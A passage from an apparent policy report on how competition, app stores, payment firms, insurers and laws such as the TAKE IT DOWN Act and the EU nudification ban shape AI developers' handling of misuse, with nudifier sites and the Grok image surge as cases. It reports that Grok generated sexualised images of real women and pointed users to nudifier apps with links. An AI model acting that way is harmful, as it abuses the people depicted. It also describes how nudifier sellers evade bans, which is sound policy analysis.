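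OpenAI's clause depends on what its rivals do rather than on OpenAI's own lead. A grader for the Future of Life Institute wrote that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". The same grader thought Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. Graders summed up all these developers' position as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The institute believes this encourages a race to the bottom, because each company's exemption depends on what the others do.

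A conditional promise is sometimes at least as good as an absolute one. "I will be careful if you are" can support cooperation if each side can see what the other is doing, and players in the laboratory race tended to follow a rival's safe choice. But a company can see a rival's launch and not its internal tests, so a suspicious company may use its exemption against a rival that was being careful. A conditional promise also gives up an advantage of an absolute one, since in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues a firm slows its rivals by making a commitment they believe.

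### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main explanation is that the total risk depends on all developers. It argues that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the displacement argument applied to companies instead of users. The reason is coherent but also convenient, because any company that wants to keep selling can use it.

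In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons for the change. Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. One trial in a biology laboratory took so long that stronger models were available before it finished. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the best-resourced state hackers, might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Competition caused neither the unclear test results nor the difficulty of the security standard, so it explains only part of the change.

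Anthropic also made the change in anticipation, writing that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". The revision is therefore good evidence that expected competition weakened a promise, and a document gives the reason, which is rare. It does not show that Anthropic had skipped a safeguard to keep up.

Some of Anthropic's promises remain in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company still commits unconditionally to its existing level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic says its original policy pushed it to develop those classifiers, at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. If so, competition can also spread good practice, as long as the leading companies want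 to be seen as careful.

These policies mostly concern catastrophes. Anthropic deals with ordinary misuse under its separate usage policy, and the clause about its lead would not excuse it for ignoring a fraud victim just because a rival did. The clauses are strong evidence that competition weakens promises to delay powerful models, but only indirect evidence about how firms respond to nudification.

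### Signatures on voluntary pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed and have all published one, though the pledge did not prompt every framework, since Anthropic published its first version eight months before the summit. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also signed, but more than two years later the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either company, and neither faced a formal penalty.

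Anthropic (2026) lists three more pledges among its voluntary commitments: a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich countries, a business pledge from Seoul, and the Trusted Tech Alliance. It says such frameworks overlap considerably. A company can therefore sign several pledges that require much the same work.

Whether a company signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a poor guide to its grade in the index. Mistral signed the code in 2025 and came last in the index a year later, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth.

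### Whether experts blame competition

Experts who study AI risks take competition seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, participants rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. This method reduces the influence of well-known participants and lets people correct misunderstandings.

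The experts rated the expected severity of competitive dynamics over five years at 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and below 10% with practical safety measures. Five other risks stayed above 10% even with such measures.

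These numbers are averages of opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which are very different events. The definition of competitive dynamics also included the claim that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the survey assumed the effect that the economic models and experiments are meant to test. The survey covered races between states as well as companies, and it did not measure how quickly anyone answers a complaint.

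### When conduct differs from the promise

If published promises governed conduct, companies with better safety frameworks should have better records on harm. Across the nine companies in the index, grades for the two have a high rank correlation of 0.74, but most of it comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lead on both. Among the other six, the correlation is only 0.06. xAI, for example, had a better-graded framework than Z.ai but a much worse record. Even the overall correlation may be overstated, since a grader impressed by a company's policy could grade its conduct more generously.

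Firms sometimes act more carefully than they have promised to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets no danger threshold for hacking, though the separate framework the company uses to comply with the law does assess that risk. Yet Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It gave a preview to selected partners and over 40 other organisations so that they could secure their software, and it released a successor with added safeguards to the public only in June. In July, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the graders, nevertheless wrote on the Future of Life Institute's summary page that companies planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

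Competition therefore does not always push a company to sell its strongest model to everyone at once. However, the Future of Life Institute describes the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos as unprecedented, so Anthropic was probably ahead of its rivals and had less to lose by waiting. A stronger test would be whether a company holds back a dangerous model when a rival is close behind.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's weaker promises also led to weaker safeguards against ordinary misuse. The test of ten chatbots, in which Claude did best, took place before the February revision. Repeating the test on a current version of Claude would be an easy way to look for a decline, though the new score would also reflect every other change to the model since then.

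## Pressure from app stores, payment firms, hosts, insurers and buyers

Gatekeepers such as app stores, payment firms and hosts can often act within hours and without a court order, because their terms let them drop a product that people use for abuse. Their threats matter most to firms that cannot easily find another provider. Nudification is a good test of this power, because even an operator who ignores every complaint needs a web address and a way to get paid.

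### The nudification trade

Estimates of the trade's size depend on what researchers count. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reviewed 85 websites in 2025 and put their combined income at up to $36 million a year, or about $420,000 per site. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 sites in March 2026, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month. The second list includes face-swapping and general editing tools that people can use to undress someone in an image, so the rise from 85 to 181 sites does not necessarily mean the trade doubled in a year.

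Mainstream companies keep most of these sites running. The table shows how many of the 181 sites used or displayed each company's services.

| Company | Service | Sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | Delivers pages and protects against attacks | 104 |
| Google | Tag Manager, a tool for managing tracking code | 93 |
| Namecheap | Registers web addresses | 65 |
| Square | Processes payments | 39 |
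| Vercel | Hosts the pages users see | 28 |
| Stripe | Processes payments | At least 25 |
| PayPal | Processes payments | 20 |

The payment figures count names and code found on the sites, and some sites may show a familiar logo only to look trustworthy. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found no evidence that the companies knew what they were supporting. A company could plausibly have been unaware of any single customer, but the problem was public by 2025, when Lakatos and Mantzarlis reported that Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of the 85 sites they studied and that users could log in to 53 with a Google account. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* later found Google login on six of ten leading nudifiers and Cloudflare on five.

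The trade also has fewer owners than websites. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 busy sites closely, it found at least 12 groups of sites that seemed to share an operator. One business had registered companies in England and Belize and chosen Estonian law for its terms of service. Closing a single site may therefore have little effect on its owner.

### App stores and small apps

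Apple and Google decide which apps most phone users can easily install, and they take up to 30% of what users spend inside them. Both ban apps that undress people, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 64 such apps, with 47 in Apple's store, 55 in Google's and 38 in both. The project's testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked for nudity, or put the women's faces on naked bodies.

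The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in lifetime revenue. Many were general video or photo editors, so much of that revenue probably didn't come from nudification. Even if they took the full 30% commission, the two stores would have earned about $35 million between them. That is a tiny amount for companies of their size, so neglect explains their conduct better than greed does.

Several groups checked the stores again over the following months.

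| Date in 2026 | Apple | Google | Who checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 January | 47 apps | 55 apps | Tech Transparency Project |
| Days later | 27 removed | 31 removed | Tech Transparency Project |
| March | Apps easy to find | Apps easy to find | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| April | 18 apps | 20 apps | Tech Transparency Project |
| June | None found | None found | Institute for Strategic Dialogue, same search terms as in March |
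| July | 8 apps | 5 apps | San Francisco City Attorney |

The April figures come from Android Authority (2026), which adds that those apps had $122 million in revenue, more than the larger group had in January. The stores had evidently not removed the most lucrative apps. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) says that the stores' advertisements and search suggestions were still leading people to nudifiers, so Apple and Google were removing some of these apps while promoting others.

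By June, app store searches for the usual words, such as "nudify", found nothing. But sellers described most of the 13 apps that San Francisco named in July as face-swapping tools, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. Sellers can get around a ban on the word "nudify" by changing an app's description, but a tester who uploads a photograph will still find out what the app does.

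Small developers can respond quickly when a gatekeeper might remove them. Bizo Mobile, a Polish company, makes a dress-up app with over 10 million downloads but only a little over $100,000 in revenue. On 23 January, after the Tech Transparency Project contacted it, the company said it had fixed the Android version that day and needed longer for the iPhone version. The report includes no retest of the app, so it shows only how quickly the company announced a fix.

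Another app, WonderSnap, made a topless video on Android but blocked the same request on an iPhone. The iPhone version still accepted a request to show the woman dancing in a bikini. Apple's review may have been stricter, or the developer may have updated one version first.

### Apple, Google and Grok

The stores faced a campaign to remove Grok, which belongs to a much richer firm. On 9 January 2026, while people were using Grok to undress women in images on X, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Elon Musk dealt with the problem. Their letter appears in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office. They warned that inaction would undermine the stores' claims to be safer than direct downloads. Both stores kept both apps. Later that month, Grok was the first unpaid result for "nudify" in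 Apple's store.

Apple had been privately pressuring xAI. In April, MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) described a letter from Apple to the senators, which NBC News had obtained. According to 9to5Mac, Apple found that X and Grok broke its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. It then rejected an update to Grok because the changes did not go far enough. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple threatened to remove the app and approved it only after another submission.

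Apple therefore made xAI do more than it had first offered. But several governments were investigating or blocking Grok in the same weeks, so it is unknown how much of the improvement Apple caused. Grok also still complied with two thirds of Reuters' test requests at the end of January. An app store reviews the software on the phone, but Grok makes its images on xAI's computers, so xAI can change what the model will do after Apple has approved the app. A store would therefore have to keep testing.

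heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* reports a suspicion that the stores treat rich companies with kid gloves. Apple removed 27 small apps within days but let xAI try again. It also gave some small developers a chance to fix their apps, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Still, removing WonderSnap risks an angry email, while removing Grok risks a public fight with one of the world's richest men.

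Removal from app stores would also have hurt xAI less than it would hurt a small firm that depends on one store, because people could still have used Grok through its website or through X in a browser.

### Payment firms and Civitai

A payment company can make a product unprofitable by refusing to process its sales. It has reason to do so, since it may face lawsuits and bad publicity over what its customers sell. Unlike an app store, it can put pressure on websites, including those that share open-weight models.

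Civitai is one of the largest of those sites. Its users share adapters called LoRAs, small files trained on a few pictures that let an image model reproduce a particular face or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face increased sharply in August 2024, when the developer of the Flux image model released it for download. On Civitai, 80% of the models labelled "Celebrity" were LoRAs.

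Users could also offer rewards, called bounties, for a model of a person they chose. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice on some bounty pages that allowed only non-sexual images and non-commercial use. The person depicted could ask Civitai to remove the request, but only if they knew about it.

In 2025 mainstream payment processors withdrew from Civitai, and the site turned to cryptocurrency, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Civitai also banned all deepfakes of real people. Payment firms probably contributed to that decision, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro link Civitai's policy changes to expected scrutiny under a new American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so the ban does not clearly show what payment pressure can do alone.

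*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that after the ban, users moved about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, roughly one in seven of the almost 35,000 deepfake variants that researchers had found on such sites. Others may have gone somewhere less visible, but a newcomer could no longer find the whole collection in one place.

Many nudifiers have also found ways around the card companies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found "pay by card" buttons that actually bought cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for a bank to identify the seller. At least four of the 28 sites it studied closely accepted Telegram Stars, a currency people can buy through Apple or Google. One site with over a million visits a month recruited "dealers" to take customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo, and promised these dealers $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

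These detours cost money, but the sellers seem to have enough margin to pay for them, including any dealers they use. One service claims to have paid $2.6 million to people who brought in customers, at up to 40% of each sale. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, could not verify the total. If it is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million.

Pressure from payment firms has little effect on people who make images with free software on their own computers. Users on 4chan share guides to the whole process, and nobody has to buy anything. *From Celebrities to Anyone* also found links leading from the board's public threads to longer-lasting and less visible communities.

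### What happened after sites closed

A company that hosts a website or registers its address can take the whole site offline. The owner can move the site to another provider, but users may not follow, particularly if they arrive through old links. Several cases in the nudification trade provide evidence of what users do.

After Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members moved to a new site, MrDeepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. MrDeepfakes became the largest community of its kind. It shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

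Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, which they called A and B. For each site, they combined activity in ordinary pornography sections to estimate how active the deepfake section would have been without the shutdown and the vote. This method, called a synthetic control, works well if activity in the deepfake section would otherwise have kept following the combined activity in the ordinary sections.

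| Where | What they counted | Average weekly difference from forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site A, deepfake section | Posts | +737 |
| Site A, deepfake section | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Site B, AI-generated section | Posts | +103 |
| Site B, AI-generated section | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| 4chan, adult requests board | Posts | +3,294 |

They repeated the calculation for sections that the events should not have affected, to check whether such gaps could be chance. Each of the five gaps in the table stood out more than any of those comparisons. 4chan had only nine usable comparisons, too few for a gap of any size to reach the usual standard of significance. The board had also been offline for eleven days in April. Two other categories on site B, fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change.

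The study clearly shows that activity did not collapse, but it is weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' users moved to other sites. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of 134 a week. The increase on Site A alone was more than five times that average. Unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier near the end, its former users cannot account for most of the increase. Activity on Site A had also begun to exceed its forecast in mid-March, before either event.

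Better AI tools could also have increased posts in deepfake sections without affecting ordinary pornography, and the forecasts could not allow for that. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that interest was growing as well as moving. Their results are consistent with substantial displacement among people who post deepfakes, but they do not show what fraction of MrDeepfakes' users went elsewhere, or how many people who only watched stopped watching.

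In August 2024, San Francisco sued the owners of 16 nudifier sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). By June 2025, ten leading sites were offline or blocked in California, partly because some companies that register web addresses had cooperated. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) also announced the first settlement, in which one operator paid $100,000 and agreed never to run such a site again. By February 2026, the suit covered the operators of 22 nudifiers, as Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.

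Traffic to the remaining sites did not fall much, if at all. Indicator found that ten leading nudifiers had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits, more than double its monthly average from December to May. Clothoff may have attracted users from closed sites, but if it gained about a million visits while the ten together gained only about 400,000, some of the others probably lost visits. The ten sites do not represent the whole trade, so subtracting their gain from the closed sites' loss would not measure how much traffic moved to other sites.

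Prosecutors have since seized more web addresses. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes a seizure in June 2026, and *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) describes another in September, of sites that depicted 1,200 people.

### Casual users and the people who recruit them

Requests to Grok show the behaviour of a more casual group than the people who post on deepfake forums. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 428,000 posts between November 2025 and the start of April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most came before 12 January. After Grok appeared to stop complying in public, the requests continued but fell from over 33,000 in February to about 15,000 in March.

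Many people evidently stopped asking, though it is unclear from the figures whether they switched to something else. Some were looking for other tools. Patane found X users asking Grok which app had undressed a woman in a picture, and Grok replying with the names of nudifiers and links to them. But when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked Grok and five other chatbots for a list of such apps, all six refused. A firm that blocks misuse of its own product also has to make sure the product does not send people to another one.

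Social networks and search engines can make that search harder. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the ten busiest sites on the Institute's list received 25% of their visits from unpaid search results, 3.6% from social networks and 2.7% from display advertising. About half came from people who went directly to the site. Cutting off advertising would therefore remove few visits immediately, but it might prevent many people from learning the address.

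Sellers adapt to these limits too. Patane describes advertisements that replaced the word "undress" with hints such as "spicy", and web pages that showed automated checks a harmless version. About 45,000 probably automated accounts on X promoted one service more than 74,000 times in eleven months. Indicator counted over 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms in 2025, although Meta had publicly promised to act against them.

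Removing one service can still be effective against that service. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of one popular nudifier on Reddit dwindled after changes to terms of service in October 2025. But most of the leading promoters shared referral links for several nudifiers, so they could keep earning money from the others.

### Insurers

There is less public evidence of pressure from insurers, business customers and model suppliers than from app stores, so the case for relying on them rests more on their incentives than on results.

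An insurer can refuse to cover AI, charge more for a risky product, or make cover depend on an audit. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A firm whose policy includes such an exclusion must bear the excluded losses itself or buy special cover. That may make a well-funded firm more careful, but a firm with few assets to lose can carry on uninsured.

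Insurance premiums are a better incentive if they depend on a developer's safeguards, but insurers set them by the claims they expect to pay rather than by all the harm caused. If most victims never sue, the discount an insurer can offer for a safeguard may be less than the safeguard costs.

An audit could require a firm to test its filters, keep someone on duty and record how long repairs take, though the insurer would still have to check the records. Ordinary liability policies can slow part of a firm's response because they often forbid the policyholder to admit fault or pay a victim without the insurer's consent. The firm may then stop talking to a victim it could have helped.

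Insurers can most easily influence a small company when its customers require proof of insurance. They have little influence over nudifiers, whose customers don't ask for it, and none over a person who downloads a model. Very rich firms can pay claims themselves. SpaceX set aside $530 million for legal liabilities related to Grok, which suggests that an insurer's threat to withdraw would have had little effect on it.

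### Business customers and model suppliers

A school or employer that buys a chatbot can write safeguards into the contract. It might require the seller to report misuse within a day, fix it within a week and let an outsider test the repair. Missing a deadline could lead to a refund or the end of the contract. This ties the penalty directly to response time, and it is a strong threat to a small firm with a few large customers.

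But buyers mostly protect themselves. A school has good reason to demand that a chatbot not help its pupils make nude pictures of one another, but little reason to ask how the seller treats strangers harmed through its public app. Buyers can also press for looser restrictions, as the Pentagon did when it left Anthropic for a supplier whose terms it preferred. Consumer nudifier apps have no careful institutional buyers.

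A developer has similar power over the deployers that rent its model. It can require them to pass on complaints and cut off their access the same day if they do not. Small deployers are the easiest to pressure because they cannot train a replacement. But a developer that cuts off a deployer loses a customer, and the Center for American Progress found that no developer imposed all the requirements the Center recommended.

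A model developer's terms constrain a deployer much less once the deployer has its own copy of an open-weight model. Stable Diffusion's licence made users responsible for lawful use, yet the model became a common basis for nudifiers. Stability AI could in principle sue a nudifier's operator, but would first have to find them. Such terms also don't constrain a firm like xAI that supplies its own model and reaches users through its own social network.

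### Lawful users can lose their livelihoods too

Gatekeepers act quickly because they do not have to prove their case to a judge, but this also lets them cut off people who have done nothing wrong. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (2024) describes payment apps freezing or closing sex workers' accounts even when the work is legal. American law does not require the apps to do this. Banks may also close sex workers' accounts, and often keep the money. A payment firm that decides all sexual AI is too risky could also cut off an artist who draws fictional adults.

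Governments can also use gatekeepers to remove things the law allows. The senators who wanted Grok removed complained that Apple and Google had quickly taken down ICEBlock and Red Dot, apps for reporting immigration enforcement, under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?* notes that ICEBlock had been available for at least three months before Apple acted. The senators considered those apps lawful and Grok's images probably illegal, but officials with the opposite view could use the same power.

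Defenders of gatekeepers can reply that no company has to do business with a seller of abuse, and that victims should not have to wait for a court. San Francisco's lawsuit took almost ten months to produce its first settlement. The defenders' argument is convincing when applied to a site that advertises nude pictures of someone's ex-girlfriend. It is weaker for a general photo editor, and weaker still when the gatekeepers are two companies that control nearly every phone.

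Better procedures would answer much of the objection without making gatekeepers slow. A store could test an app with pictures of fictional people, tell the developer exactly what failed, and suspend only the image feature while the developer repaired it or appealed. A payment firm could return the money it was holding unless a court ordered otherwise. The company that controls a web address should need stronger evidence than an app store before it acts, because suspending the address takes down the whole site.

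San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google in July 2026 followed part of this approach. They named 13 apps and gave the stores 28 days to remove them and cut ties with their developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026). A named list lets developers dispute their inclusion and outsiders check what happened to each app. Because Apple warned xAI privately, neither the public nor Grok's victims could check what came of the warning for three months.

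## Laws and regulators

A government usually has to publish its rule, apply it to every firm in the same position and defend it in court, whereas Apple could threaten xAI in private and accept whatever changes it liked. Law is therefore slower than pressure from a company like Apple, but it gives victims a published rule to cite when a firm ignores them.

Some of the main laws require platforms to delete images on request, some ban a kind of tool, and some require large developers to plan for disasters and report them. The table covers the laws most relevant to misuse.

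| Law | Who must comply | Deadline for responding | Maximum fine | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Platforms of any size that mainly carry users' posts | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation | 19 May 2026 |
| Nudification ban (EU) | Any firm offering such a system in the EU | None in days | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2026 |
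| Rules for general-purpose models (EU) | Developers, with stricter duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk (over 10²⁵ training operations) | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with fines only above $500 million in revenue | Report a critical incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
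| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in revenue | Report a safety incident within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 1 January 2027 |

### Removal within 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) says the Act immediately made it a crime in certain circumstances to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) notes that the removal duty applies to services that are open to the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content. There is no size threshold, so a hobby forum has the same two days as Instagram to remove reported images.

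This is the only deadline in the table that an ordinary victim can use, and it is demanding. In 2025, online services took an average of 2.6 days to remove material after NCMEC notified them. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency that enforces the Act, suggests that platforms number every request so that victims like Maddie, the student whose reports X did not answer, can follow its progress.

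A platform that ignored 1,000 valid removal requests could owe $53 million, based on the penalty in Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. According to the National Law Review, the FTC sent warning letters to several platforms when the duty to act on these requests began, but did not name them.

The Act regulates the platforms where images appear and mostly does not regulate the tools that generate them. A nudifier that sends a picture straight to its customer is not a forum for users' posts, so it probably has no removal duty. X must delete a picture when the victim asks, but the Act does not require xAI to change Grok. At the height of the surge, X could have honoured every request on time while Grok posted another 200,000 sexualised images of women each day. *Title 47, §223a* also extends the removal duty only to known identical copies, and an image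 generator can produce a slightly different copy in seconds.

Platforms have good reason to delete too much. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. Suppose only one request in a hundred is valid and the FTC fines a platform for every valid request it ignores. Ignoring a request then costs $531 on average, while deleting the picture costs almost nothing. This helps victims, but also anyone who wants a newsworthy or satirical picture removed and calls it intimate.

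### Banning nudification tools

The EU banned nudification tools themselves through an amendment to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), about eleven months after the Grok surge.

The AI Act uses "provider" for a firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so the operator of a nudifier is a provider even if another company trained the model. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The provider of a general image tool also breaks it if such images are a foreseeable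 and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the tool lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

Those last few words make a firm's response part of what the law requires. A company could launch with a reasonable filter and still break the ban by failing to fix a reported flaw. A regulator could now examine conduct like xAI's one-day fix of May 2025, which users later bypassed. But the law sets no deadline in days, so regulators and courts will have to decide how quickly a firm must act.

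The law's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on complaints. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The duty to correct a known problem depends on how the firm distributes the system, and the law specifically mentions open-source releases. An open-weight developer therefore does not have to repair copies on other people's computers, which would be impossible, but it may still have to explain why it released the model without better protection.

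The ban would not have covered much of what Grok produced in public. It covers images of exposed genitals, buttocks and breasts and of sexually explicit activity, but expressly excludes partially nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. A picture that puts a colleague in an ordinary bikini is humiliating, but the ban does not cover it. Canadian MPs went further in spring 2026 by amending a criminal bill to cover "nearly nude" images, though they voted down a proposal to add other sexualised or humiliating scenes.

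A fine could also be too small to deter the firms that most deserve it. The AI Act caps fines for large companies at the higher of €35 million and 7% of turnover, but for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two. The nudifiers that Lakatos and Mantzarlis studied earned at most about $420,000 a year each on average. Seven per cent of that is $29,400, less than four weeks' income. Lawmakers meant the lower cap to spare honest start-ups, and it does, but a nudifier that expects to pay less than a month's income can treat the fine as a business expense, so an order to leave the market would hurt it more.

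*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban began, citing research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge enforcement, but the traffic figures imply that perfect enforcement inside the EU would affect about a sixth of the sites' visits, unless it drove their owners out of business.

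The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudifiers from spreading, which may matter more than fining the sites. Responsibility for the sites themselves is divided among regulators. The EU's AI Office supervises AI systems when the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, and the Commission has the powers of a market regulator over AI built into very large platforms. Grok falls into both categories. A small nudifier that runs on another company's model generally falls to a national authority, and Ireland's authority was five months old when the ban began.

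The Next Web argues that bans aimed at named consumer products leave the underlying models online. AI Forensics audited Spaces, small applications that people run on the hosting site Hugging Face, and found that only 3% moderated their own output. The article's argument clearly holds for a bare model file, but a Space that works in a browser looks more like an AI system as the EU defines it. Its creator may therefore count as a provider, though that creator may be hard to find.

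Britain first targeted the people who create such deepfakes. It sped up a law against creating them in mid-January 2026, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, and planned to ban the tools by the end of the year. The EU's ban, by contrast, does not cover people who make the images for themselves, because the AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use. Their victims must rely on criminal law or sue for breach of privacy.

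### Duties on the largest developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address larger-scale dangers. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The eight killings at Tumbler Ridge would fall below that threshold, as would every image Grok made.

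Revenue thresholds give small firms the exemption they want. A developer with revenue under $500 million faces no fines under SB 53, and New York copied the figure when it amended the RAISE Act. Exempting small firms is sensible for catastrophic risks, because most of them cannot afford to train the most capable models. It would be a mistake for misuse, since the 85 nudifiers that Lakatos and Mantzarlis studied together earned at most $36 million a year, less than a tenth of the threshold.

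The fines are modest for the firms subject to them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 can fine. New York's legislature passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million before signing.

EU rules for general-purpose models come closer to covering ordinary misuse. Developers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The code of practice that many of them signed sets reporting deadlines, including ten days if a model's involvement has led to a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. A firm could meet these deadlines without fixing anything.

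### How governments reacted to Grok

Grok is the closest thing to a natural experiment on regulation, because dozens of authorities faced the same product in the same weeks. Times in the table start from 28 December 2025, when X Corp. says it learned of the surge.

| Authority | First formal step | Days | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | 13 | Restored access on 1 February |
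| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | 14 | Restored access on 23 January |
| Ofcom (UK) | Opened an investigation on 12 January | 15 | Still publishing updates in October |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January | 17 | Sent a demand to stop on 16 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | 19 | Restored access on 21 January |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | 29 | No decision by 3 December |

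The blocks initially appeared to work best. Malaysia lifted its block after X introduced further safety measures, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove particular tools. Both countries got a response in less than two weeks. Japan instead sent a written request on 9 January under a law that has no penalties, and a week later its minister said X had not replied.

The order of events makes it hard to attribute Grok's main changes largely to the countries' blocks. xAI imposed its first broad limit on 8 January, before any country had blocked Grok. The wider restriction of 14 January came four days after Indonesia's block and two days before the Philippines'. Ofcom's investigation, Apple's private pressure and the bad publicity could also have influenced the company, and probably more than one of them did.

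A better experiment would compare Grok in countries that blocked it with Grok in similar countries that did not, using the same photographs and requests, but nobody seems to have published one. The results might well have differed by country, because X had said it would stop some images only where they were illegal. The available evidence is Reuters' test, in which Grok still complied with two thirds of requests in late January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had let it back in. The reporters may have been using a less restricted version than people in Malaysia. A government that has blocked a product could run such a test before lifting the block, when it has the most bargaining power.

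Blocking Grok also cuts off people who use it for homework, and determined users can get around a block with a VPN. Blocks suit emergencies in which a firm refuses to switch off a dangerous feature itself.

### Investigations that outlast the scandal

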